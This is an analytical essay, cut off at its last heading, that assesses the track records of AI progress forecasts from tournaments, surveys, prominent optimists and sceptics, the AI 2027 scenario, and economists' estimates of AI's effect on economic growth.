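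Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, warned that tournaments suit long-run questions poorly, because feedback comes slowly and good short-run signs of long-run outcomes are hard to find. More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. If Bostrom does affirm it, the likelihood ratio will be 9 in the experts' favour. If he doesn't, it will be 99 to 91, or about 1.1, in the superforecasters' favour. Doubters who give an event a very low probability gain little credit when it doesn't happen, because the other side also thought it unlikely.

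### Other contests from the same years

Forecasters had also underestimated benchmark scores before the tournament. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best scores AI would reach each June from 2022 to 2025. He reported in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) that the first results on MATH and MMLU were far above what most forecasters expected. The forecasting platform may have contributed to the miss, because it sometimes stopped people from entering ranges as wide as they wanted, according to a comment on *AI forecasting one year in*. The commenter thought this might explain why his MMLU forecast missed, but that the MATH score of 50.3% would very probably have surprised him anyway.

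According to Sarma and colleagues, machine-learning researchers in Steinhardt's contest were better calibrated by the second year, while superforecasters kept underestimating progress. An error that continues after feedback is more worrying than a single surprise, but two years of forecasts on closely related benchmarks provide few independent tests.

Forecasts that weren't about benchmarks erred the other way. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, commissioned 111 questions from Metaculus in 2019. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Javier Prieto, 2023) covers the 69 that had clear answers by June 2023. The Metaculus crowd had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. Its forecasts of economic indicators were also slightly too high, but chance could explain the difference. The errors cancelled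 out across all 69 questions, leaving no sign of overall bias.

These results don't show that AI advanced quickly while its importance lagged behind. As Prieto points out, the computing questions were mostly about large supercomputers that aren't used much for AI, and the number of papers over six months depends on when conference deadlines fall. Most of the questions also resolved before ChatGPT's release or soon after. But someone can make the same crowd look too cautious by quoting only the benchmark questions, or too excited by quoting only the others.

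AI researchers have a better record on some older forecasts. In the first AI Impacts survey, from 2016, they gave dates for specific milestones, and *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey* found them well calibrated. A reader who had started a similar project agreed with the overall finding but would have judged several milestones differently. For example, AI could write good Python code, but it didn't use the kind of neural network the survey had specified. Because so few milestones have come due, disputes like this can change a forecaster's score.

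### LEAP's forecasts so far

Few of LEAP's forecasts have come due yet. Its clearest early miss was on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a benchmark of difficult programming problems. In November and December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best model would solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Shortly after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

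However, the test had only 15 problems, according to a reader's comment on the institute's post, so 33% means five problems and the experts' 14% means about two. When LEAP asked the question, each of the top four models had solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 raised the number solved by at least one model from three to five. The experts' 2030 forecast was clearly too low, since a model reached it about five years early, but a difference of three problems is weak evidence about AI progress in general.

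In April and May 2026, LEAP asked people to forecast the longest time horizon at 80% success that METR would measure by the end of the year. The best figure then was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. More than four-fifths of the rise that experts expected by the end of the year had therefore occurred less than three weeks after the survey opened. Some later respondents may have seen the new figure before answering and given higher forecasts as a result.

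LEAP also asked when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a benchmark that measures how well AI predicts events (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024). The median forecast was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public. In July 2026 the institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were already statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

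Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes this. In *Not So Fast* (2026), it objects that the human forecasts date from 2024 and came from people who, unlike its own teams, mostly worked alone and hardly updated their answers. It also suspects that the best systems may be copying prediction-market prices. The company has an obvious interest in the answer, but the institute also warns that its comparison with the 2024 forecasts becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn.

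A separate contest on Metaculus compares AI systems with professional forecasters on current questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the ten professionals were still ahead in the summer of 2026, by an average of 0.26 points per question. That lead could easily be luck, and it is down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. AI hasn't clearly beaten the best human forecasters on either test, but it has come close sooner than LEAP's dates suggest.

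### When the forecasters expect fast progress

Superforecasters and academics might underestimate AI because they know less about it, or take it less seriously, than people who follow it closely. A survey of 421 people by AI Digest, a site that explains developments in AI, shows how well such followers forecast. It ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 (*How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, 2025), and most respondents came through the site's newsletter and its posts on X. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and three-quarters gave it more than a 10% chance of leading to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

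The table shows the results from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Some respondents also gave ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer, and the last column shows how many of those ranges did.

| | At the start | Median forecast for 2025 | Result | 80% ranges that held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning problems (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
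| SWE-bench Verified: real software faults | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 58% |
| Americans who call technology the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% | 73% |

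The forecasters were about right overall on benchmarks. Their forecasts were too low on Cybench and OSWorld, too high on SWE-bench Verified, and almost exact on the other two. It helped that OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%. Epoch AI reports that the median FrontierMath forecast was far too low before the announcement and about 10% too high after it.

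The largest error was on revenue, which was nearly twice the forecast. The starting figure was partly out of date, since the three companies' annualised revenue was probably about $6.4 billion by the end of 2024. Even so, many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, which would have given at most $19 billion from the correct starting point, but it grew nearly fivefold. Even people who expected AI to transform the world within a few years underestimated this growth.

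They made the opposite error about public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem. The few who said more than 5% thought job losses or safety fears would make people more concerned.

Across all seven questions, about 77% of the ranges contained the actual result, close to the ideal 80%, but calibration varied by subject. Respondents were slightly too cautious on three of the benchmarks and badly overconfident about revenue. (Epoch AI raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% after publication, so the figure of 86% may be out of date.) The hundreds of ranges are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they cover only seven outcomes and one surprise on revenue could make most people's ranges miss at once.

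The record also gives little help in choosing between early and late dates for high-level machine intelligence, because people who agree on next year's benchmark scores can still disagree by decades about what those scores imply about its arrival. The AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario, says in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that since respondents were about right on benchmarks, a naive reading would put the world roughly on track for 2030, their median date. But respondents who expected the milestone after 2030 scored slightly better on the benchmark questions than those who expected it earlier, though the difference could easily be chance.

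### Motive, habit or the wrong comparison

Forecasters' errors mostly don't fit the pattern we would expect if they had underestimated AI because they didn't want it to succeed. The Metaculus crowd underestimated benchmark performance but overestimated computing power and research output. The superforecasters, who had the most to lose if machines could forecast as well as they do, gave the earliest date for that to happen. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) emphasises that many of them said beating the benchmark wouldn't mean much. Some may have said this to defend their status, but their technical objections to the benchmark are reasonable whatever their motives.

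The forecasts of public concern look more like wishful thinking. People who think AI could kill everyone probably want the public to worry about it, and they expected the public to worry more than it did. But they may just have judged the public by the people they know, who are likely to be interested in AI too.

Payment might have reduced wishful thinking in the 2022 tournament, but it can't work on every question. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* discusses the worry that nobody can collect a prize for correctly predicting human extinction, and that experts may unconsciously care more about their reputations. Both groups could be rewarded for accurate forecasts of MMLU scores, so their errors there are harder to excuse.

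A habit of caution explains some of the difference between superforecasters and experts. In geopolitics most things stay the same from one year to the next, so good forecasters learn to doubt predictions of dramatic change. This habit would lead superforecasters to expect less change than experts, as they did on both AI and climate technology. But the habit can't be very strong, because they predicted 32 times as much carbon capture as there was. It also doesn't seem to be permanent, since by spring 2026 their forecasts of METR's time horizon were at least as high as the experts'.

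The forecasters may also have chosen the wrong comparison class, the set of past cases from which they estimate what usually happens. Someone who compares a new benchmark with technology in general, instead of with other recent AI benchmarks, will expect slow gains rather than a steep rise once models start solving any of the problems. Epoch AI found this kind of mistake in the reasons people gave for their Cybench forecasts. Some argued that the tasks looked hard instead of extending the trend. The same mistake could explain the climate errors if forecasters expected hydrogen plants to get cheaper as quickly as solar panels had.

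This explanation fits the mixture of high and low errors better than motive or caution does, but it is the easiest to invent afterwards, because some comparison class will fit any result. Even a sensible class can produce a bad forecast. People who forecast AI revenue from the companies' own past growth came out far too low because growth sped up.

What forecasters want to be true can also affect which comparisons seem natural to them. A sceptic may think first of self-driving cars and an enthusiast of chess programs, without either noticing that this choice determined the forecast. Organisers could check for this by asking people to name their comparison cases before giving a number, then giving a random half of them a different set. If this changed their forecasts a lot, the choice of cases would be a major influence, and organisers could then test whether people with more to lose from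 AI chose cases where progress was slower.

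## How have well-known optimists and sceptics done?

Most people get their expectations of AI from a few famous people, not from tournament forecasters. Those famous people make their predictions in interviews and blog posts, usually without probabilities, so their records take more interpretation to judge. The same rule should apply to optimists and sceptics. For each prediction, a fair judge needs to know what was claimed and when, when it was due to come true, what happened, and whether the verdict depends on a generous reading.

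### Early predictions

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. His prediction had failed by 1985 under any interpretation. Around the same time as Simon's prediction, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that the programs of the day, which followed explicit rules, could not capture what people know without rules. He was right about those programs. But he set no date, and today's systems learn from data, so whether their success counts against him depends on how broadly we interpret his argument.

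In *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala collected 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. Experts contradicted one another, and their predictions looked no different from those of non-experts or from earlier predictions whose dates had already passed. The most common prediction was that AI was 15 to 25 years away, as Simon had predicted. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh examined five famous predictions, including Dreyfus's, and concluded that experts are generally overconfident and that explicit models do better than expert judgement.

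### What optimists predicted

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better than them within five years, or perhaps ten. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus treats this as a claim that AI would replace radiologists, and in *Review of past predictions* he forecast that it would replace few if any of them in 2025. If Hinton meant only that AI would read scans better than radiologists do, he was partly right, because the AI that Agarwal and colleagues tested did better than most of the radiologists in their study. But hospitals still need radiologists, so his advice to stop training them was wrong.

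In March 2025 Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. He also predicted that it would write essentially all code within a year, according to Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026). The first prediction was due by September 2025. Taylor, in *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review of such forecasts, judged it "false in the relevant sense", because the number of lines is a poor measure of who does the work. It is also unclear whose code Amodei meant. Even on a generous reading that counts only companies that use AI heavily, the second prediction, due in March 2026, would be hard to defend.

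Elon Musk guessed in April 2024 that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. Taylor calls this mostly false, though she notes that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge. In 2025 Musk predicted "digital superintelligence", which he defined as AI smarter than any human at anything, by the end of 2026. He took the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis to mean that superintelligence had arrived, which is a much easier test than his own definition.

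Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, claimed in early 2025 that AI agents were about to start a "digital labor revolution" worth trillions of dollars. Newport says in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* that no such revolution happened that year. He describes OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent spending 14 minutes failing to choose an item from a drop-down menu.

Some optimists have done much better. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, wrote a year-by-year forecast called *What 2026 Looks Like*. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says he got nearly everything right, but lists three misses. AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022, three years earlier than he predicted. The United States restricted chip exports to China that same year, two years earlier than he predicted. AI propaganda didn't increase as he had expected. This assessment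 comes from someone who wrote *AI 2027* with him, so it is less convincing than the same assessment from a rival would be.

### How *AI 2027* has fared

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI takes over programming and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. Eli Lifland, who worked on it, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that its timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when the team began writing. They wanted the scenario to be as plausible as such a detailed story could be, knowing that each added detail made it less likely to come true.

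AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) measures the pace of progress against the scenario, where 100% means events are on schedule and 50% means they are moving half as fast. In February the project put the overall pace at about 65%. The table shows some of the predictions.

| | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best SWE-bench Verified score, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
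| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18bn | about $20bn |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500bn | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead over other US companies | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The 65% figure depends on several choices. The project averaged the 15 predictions by category because seven of them concerned computing power. A simple average would have given 75%, and the median 84%. Progress on METR's time horizon at 80% success was at 104% of the pace in a central version of the project's forecasting model, but at only 66% of the pace in the graph it originally published, which contained an error.

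The speed-up that AI gives to AI research was one of the weakest categories, and the blog Second Thoughts drew attention to its score of 17%. Someone who appears to have worked on the grading replied there that the score was so low mainly because the project had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025, not because the speed-up had grown that slowly since.

The project also graded its descriptions of events and judged most of them to be on schedule. It had predicted that agents used as personal assistants would be unreliable and struggle to find users, which is much closer to Newport's account of 2025 than to Benioff's. But a reader asked how the project could grade the leading company's margin without naming the company.

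In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to about 75%, with a range of 70% to 90%. Part of the rise could come from dropping its mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which had included the SWE-bench miss, though it also dropped predictions about computing power, most of which had been on schedule. Its largest error was about public concern. It also admitted that its account of mid-2026 was "more of a miss", because China had apparently not merged its AI projects as the scenario described.

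These grades don't test the most important claim, that AI will go from automating programming to superintelligence within about a year. If progress continued at 75% of the scenario's pace, AI would reach the programming milestone in mid-2027. The project defines this milestone as the point when the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

### What sceptics predicted

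Marcus published 25 predictions for 2025, divided into high, medium and low confidence. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he counts 16 of the 17 high-confidence ones as correct. Two of them contradicted what prominent optimists expected. He predicted that there would be no AGI that year, contrary to Musk's guess, and that no AI system would solve more than four of the tasks he had agreed on with the researcher Miles Brundage. Taylor, who did not make these predictions, also marks the second one correct.

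But many of the 17 were easy. In nine of them Marcus predicted that something would continue, such as copyright lawsuits, false statements by chatbots and weak American regulation. Predicting no change would have got most of these right, as it did on many questions in the 2022 tournament. His count also leaves out the eight predictions he was less sure of. One was that 2025 "could well be the year" when the valuations of major AI companies began to fall. OpenAI's valuation rose from $300 billion in April to $500 billion in October, but no outcome could have proved "could well be" wrong.

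Marcus graded his predictions for 2024 even more generously. He called all seven of his main predictions "pretty much right on the money", with a possible caveat for OpenAI's o3 model. He had predicted seven to ten models as good as GPT-4 and no massive advance. But far more than ten models reached that level, judged by the computing power used to train them, and someone who considers reasoning models like o3 a massive advance would mark the second prediction wrong too. He did say he was "flat out wrong about investors", because he had doubted that OpenAI would raise another large round of funding.

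Yann LeCun has mostly criticised what AI systems can do without saying how long the limits will last. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in early 2022, he said AI had less common sense than a house cat and nobody had really succeeded in training it to represent the world by watching video. He also had no idea how to get machines to learn plans made up of smaller plans. These were fair descriptions of the field at the time. He also used the example of the teenage driver, which he repeated in November 2026.

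He later made a more specific claim, telling an audience that language models lack the ability to plan and to interact meaningfully with the physical world, according to Columbia Engineering's *Meta’s Yann LeCun asks how AIs will match and exceed human-level intelligence*. Later evidence counts against the claim about planning. In May 2026 Claude Opus 4.7 finished the video game Pokémon Red in about 112,000 steps over several months. LeCun could reply that a game is much simpler than the physical world, where his doubts have proved more accurate. Nobody has agreed on a test of whether AI understands the world as well as a cat.

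Yann LeCun also argued in March 2024 that models which produce text one piece at a time are not the way to superhuman intelligence, according to *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*. This claim has no deadline, so if he is right, we could wait forever without confirming it, whereas someone who predicts AGI by 2025 is plainly wrong in 2026. Sceptics who leave out a date can therefore go longer without being proved wrong.

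Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted in their book *AI Snake Oil* that AI would not beat trained people at forecasting geopolitical events for at least a decade. The critic Ren and his colleagues gave a 60% chance that it would do so by the end of November 2026, and would count beating superforecasters who work without AI. AI has come very close to the best human forecasters, as the disputes over ForecastBench and the Metaculus contest show, so a decade now looks much too long even if Ren's date was slightly early.

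Other sceptics have published predictions that are easier to check. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, updates a public record of dated predictions. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) opens with its author imagining himself gloating at Christmas 2027, then realising that this wouldn't count unless he published his predictions first. He expects that AI still won't be "meaningfully self-improving" by then. That prediction may be hard to settle, since people already disagree about whether METR's findings at Anthropic qualify.

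### Changing one's mind in public

Kokotajlo and his colleagues moved their dates later during 2025, and in January 2026 eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* reported that a leading "doomsayer" was rethinking his timeline. By April, Kokotajlo's median for the automation of programming had moved earlier again, from late 2029 to mid-2028. The AI Futures Project attributed this partly to METR's revised time horizons and results from new models. Kokotajlo has revised his forecast in both directions and explained why, so he is at least not defending a fixed position.

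The project's model gave December 2028 for a similar milestone, but Lifland expected it in 2030 because he thought the model probably had faults nobody had noticed. He now thinks 2030 looks more accurate. His judgement may turn out better than the explicit model, contrary to the general finding of Armstrong and colleagues.

Others have found that AI was better than they thought. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, names "a key place where I was wrong". He had expected AI's 50% time horizon to be about four times as long on programming tasks with easily checked results as on METR's tasks. It now seems to be around 20 times as long. Taylor also marked down one of her own predictions. She had thought that AI might solve a particular word puzzle by 2025, but would probably still fail at something similar that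 people find easy. She says she underestimated the progress of language models, especially reasoning models.

Ajeya Cotra made a larger error in an earlier model of when transformative AI would arrive. According to a retrospective that a reader quotes in a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, she came close on spending and the price of computing power, but she assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year when they actually improved by 200%. She had relied mainly on a study of an old image-recognition task, where researchers had already made the easy gains, and then rounded the figure down. She had also said that she was least sure of this part of the model, so readers knew an error was most likely there.

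LeCun may have changed his mind about language models themselves. Marcus recalls in *Gaslighting and reality in AI* that he raised objections to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and that in 2019 LeCun played them down as being only about mathematics. But Marcus wants credit for making those objections first, so he isn't a neutral witness.

### Ten predictions that anyone can check

In January 2026 Cotra published ten predictions about what AI would be able to do by the end of the year. She gave each of five tasks about an 80% chance and each of five harder ones about a 20% chance. She scored all ten as of 13 August on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026).

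| | About 80% likely | By August | About 20% likely | By August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Pokémon, as well as a ten-year-old | Done | *Slay the Spire 2*, like a top player | Not done |
| Logistics | A child's birthday party | Unclear | A wedding with 100 guests | Far from done |
| Video | A coherent four-minute film | Very close | A ten-minute film of festival quality | Not done |
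| Making games | Two hours of a simple visual novel | Probably done | Ten hours of an excellent text game | Not done |
| Mathematics | The hardest 2026 Olympiad problem | Done | A paper for a top journal | Ambiguous |

If her probabilities were right, about five of the ten tasks should be done by the end of the year (5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2 = 5). In August, a strict judge would have counted two as done, while a generous one could have counted five by adding the visual novel, the birthday party and the mathematics paper.

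Cotra's prediction about a publishable paper shows how a forecast can become ambiguous even when the forecaster tries to be precise. AI agents had solved more than a dozen open problems, with formally checked proofs, but several people told her that the agents couldn't explain their work well enough to write a publishable paper. She had been thinking mostly about the mathematics, so she considers the prediction met "in spirit", but she admits that on a strict reading it might still fail by December.

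Cotra didn't always choose the reading that favoured AI. She used two AI models to help with the scoring, and they gave different answers about the birthday party. One answer was that AI had probably organised such a party already without anyone documenting it. The other was that it probably hadn't happened. Cotra leaned towards the second answer and marked the case unclear.

She thinks AI is reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster overall than she predicted, though this is her impression rather than a calculation from the table. She also warns that she chose the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which tends to make them easier for AI. She slightly changed the wording of the *Slay the Spire 2* prediction, which readers can see only because she published the original. The standard in the January version, in Planned Obsolescence, was a top player, and by August it was a top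 player with 50 hours of practice. AI falls short of both, so the change doesn't affect the score.

Her record for 2025 is also public. She overestimated AI's scores on nearly every benchmark but underestimated the leading companies' annualised revenue, which reached $30.5 billion rather than the $17 billion she expected.

### Why these records are weaker than tournaments

Tournament organisers choose the questions before anyone knows the answers, and every participant gives probabilities. Hardly any of the well-known predictions included a probability, so nobody can tell whether Amodei was 95% or 55% sure of his prediction about code, or score him the way organisers score forecasters.

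Taylor's review shows that the record of AI predictions depends heavily on which ones people remember. She judged 10 of the 12 predictions about 2025 false, mostly false or likely false, and nine of those 10 overestimated AI. But Taylor points out that people who make striking predictions about the near future tend to be the ones who expect impressive AI. People who think little will happen next year seldom announce it. This may explain why the tournaments showed a different pattern, with forecasters often underestimating AI on benchmarks.

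One of the 12 did include a probability. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous open questions in mathematics, in 2025. None did. The announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, came less than a year later. McLau's forecast was still wrong, but it would be a mistake to treat it only as evidence of wild optimism.

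Undefined terms make claims on both sides hard to score. Marcus called GPT-5 "underwhelming", and people who found it impressive could dispute his score indefinitely. Anthropic expected "powerful AI", with abilities matching Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but its author needed a sharper definition to estimate the chance, which he put at about 6%.

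Marcus, Cotra and the AI Futures Project also grade their own predictions. Even scrupulous forecasters may score what they meant instead of what they wrote.

### Errors that suit the forecaster

If someone's errors keep favouring his interests, that is some evidence of motive. Suppose an unmotivated person's errors are equally likely to go either way, while a motivated person's favour his interests 80% of the time. Five independent errors that all suit him then have a likelihood ratio of (0.8 ÷ 0.5)⁵, or about 10, in favour of motive. If one of the five goes the other way, the ratio falls to about 2.6, so a couple of famous mistakes are very weak evidence of motive.

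Even the ratio of 10 is usually too high. People who expect fast progress are more likely to join AI companies, so their errors could all be overestimates without any wishful thinking. A sceptic who built his reputation on finding faults in language models may also have started with honest doubts. Amodei's error about code and Marcus's error about investors both suited their positions, but we would also expect these errors from people who sincerely held those views.

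Cases where a person's beliefs conflict with their interests are more useful. LeCun now runs his own company, which gives him a business interest in doubting language models. But he expressed the same doubts in 2024, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta, which was building language models, so the new company can't have caused them. However, he was already promoting a rival approach and may have wanted it to win. Cotra's forecasts for 2025 were too high on benchmarks and too low on revenue, which doesn't fit a simple wish for AI to be strong or weak.

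Kokotajlo was struck that three ways of predicting when AI will automate programming "independently" gave nearly the same date, though he had chosen the main inputs to all three. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its members may have been unconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views, and says they tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs. Outsiders could check whether forecasters show the same bias when grading themselves by removing the names from old predictions and asking both optimists and sceptics to score them. If forecasters consistently gave themselves better marks than both groups did, that would suggest they are biased in judging their own records, even if their original predictions were honest.

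## Is the dispute over economic gains a dispute about AI capabilities?

Economists disagree about AI even more than the people who forecast its benchmark scores. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (AI Frontiers, 2026) reports published estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade that range from 0.1% to 30%. People at the two ends may expect different AI capabilities, or they may expect the same capabilities to have different economic effects. Tests of AI will eventually settle a disagreement about capabilities, but people who disagree about the effects could accept every benchmark score and still accuse each other of hype and denial.

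### Multiplying four numbers

The best-known low estimate comes from *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), by the Nobel Prize-winning economist Daron Acemoglu. It covers AI's effect on total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. Acemoglu uses Hulten's theorem, which implies that when a technology makes some tasks cheaper, productivity rises by roughly the cost saving on those tasks multiplied by their share of the economy.

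In *AI and Growth*, Aghion and Bunel (2024) write Acemoglu's calculation as a product of four numbers, then repeat it with their own reading of the evidence.

| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks exposed to AI | 19.9% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those worth automating within ten years | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Labour cost saved on each | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of the value produced | 57% | 57% | 1.0 |
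| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% | 9.7 |
| Gain per year, in percentage points | 0.07 | 0.68 | 9.7 |

Aghion and Bunel's largest change to Acemoglu's estimate is to the share of tasks exposed to AI. His figure comes from a study of which tasks AI could speed up considerably, while theirs comes from a study of the abilities that jobs require. Acemoglu's estimate that 23% of exposed tasks are worth automating comes from research on computer vision and assumes that AI stays as expensive as it was then. Aghion and Bunel assume computing costs fall by 22% a year, which makes about half of the exposed tasks worth automating after ten years. They also raise the estimated cost saving by including an experiment on programmers that Acemoglu left out because he considered its task too narrow.

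Only the change in computing costs is a forecast about future AI. The other two are choices between existing studies, and they account for most of the tenfold gap. Each choice is defensible, but all three raise the estimate, so a suspicious reader might wonder about Aghion and Bunel's motives. The same reader could wonder about Acemoglu's motives, because his estimate is at the very bottom of Aghion and Bunel's range. They get that range, 0.07 to 1.24 points a year, by trying the lowest and highest plausible value of every input. Acemoglu thinks even his own estimate may be too high, because the early experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn.

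Aghion and Bunel also estimate AI's effect by comparing it with earlier technologies. Electricity raised Europe's annual productivity growth from 1.8% to 3.1% in the 1920s, and computers raised America's from 1.4% to 2.2% around 2000. If AI does as well, it will add 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points to annual growth. The boost would end once every firm had adopted AI.

### What would make growth explode?

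The high estimates come from a different kind of model than Acemoglu's. Even if AI could do every task, at a profit and at no cost, his formula would give a productivity gain of 57% over ten years, or 5.7 points a year, which is far below 30. The formula relies on Hulten's theorem, an approximation for small changes, so it can't describe an economy that machines run by themselves.

In an ordinary economy, firms can keep buying machines, but each new one adds less output if nobody is available to work with it. If machines can replace workers, the economy can keep turning its output into more machines without running short of labour. If machines can also do research, each generation will make the next more productive, so growth will speed up.

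*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects estimates from models of this kind. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh find that if machines can do all work within 20 years, output will grow by about 18% a year and wages will fall by about 85%. Epoch AI's GATE model gives growth of 30% a year by 2035. But its lead author, Ege Erdil, says he doesn't expect American growth to average 30% over the next ten years, so quoting the model's figure as what enthusiasts believe misrepresents at least his view.

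Growth could stay much lower even with very capable AI. Research may be harder than expected, customers may prefer things made by people, and some steps may remain slow. *AI Economics* (2026) gives the example of a lawyer who drafts twice as fast but still has to meet clients and wait for court dates.

Cunningham concludes that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." This describes the gap between the most extreme models well. Acemoglu assumes that AI will affect 4.6% of tasks within ten years, whereas Korinek and Suh assume that it will be able to do all of them within 20. However, somebody would have to ask Acemoglu's readers what they would expect if they accepted Korinek and Suh's assumption, because comparing models can't show that.

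### Asking people to assume the same AI

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked five groups: 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 researchers on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took people eight hours on average. It described three levels that AI might reach by the end of 2030:

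- **Slow:** AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- **Moderate:** AI can do nearly all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses all freelance programmers, paralegals and clerical workers, and it can finish years of research in months or days. Robots can help in any home or factory.

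An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person. Participants were also told that the scenarios described what AI could do, not how widely people would use it. They estimated the probability of each scenario and forecast economic growth both unconditionally and conditional on each scenario.

On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. The table shows the median answers. Most of the results group company employees and policy researchers together as "AI experts". Growth for 2030 and 2050 is the annual average over the preceding five years.

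| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of rapid progress | 10% | 15% | 10% | 19% |
| Growth in 2030 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| Growth in 2030 if progress is rapid | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| Growth in 2050 | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Growth in 2050 if progress is rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Middle half of those answers | 3.0–4.5% | 3.1–10.0% | 2.6–5.0% | 3.1–7.0% |

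The American economy was growing by about 2.4% a year, so the unconditional forecasts imply little acceleration. Still, the economists' forecast of 2.5% for 2030 was higher than eight of the nine official and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues compared it with.

Even in the rapid scenario, the median economist expected growth of only 3.5% around 2050, some 20 years after AI had overtaken people at most kinds of work. That is about a percentage point above the unconditional forecast, enough to make the economy about 25% larger by 2050. The economists also expected rapid progress to reduce the share of adults who work or look for work from about 62% to 55% by 2050. Karger and colleagues compare this with the economists' forecast for slow progress and calculate that AI would account for roughly 10 million of the lost jobs. But none of the groups expected growth anything like that in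 the explosive models.

Economists in the survey most often explained their forecasts by saying that firms take a long time to adopt new technology, and many mentioned electricity. Aghion and Bunel describe how early electric factories kept their machines in rows beside a central drive shaft, as water-powered mills had done. The gains came about 30 years after the invention, once each machine had its own small motor and managers could rearrange the factory. The surveyed economists use this history to explain why capable AI might add little for decades. Aghion and Bunel expect the gains in the next few years because they count from the 1990s, when machine learning took off. Either side could choose a starting date that supports its forecast.

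### Two experts who disagree twice

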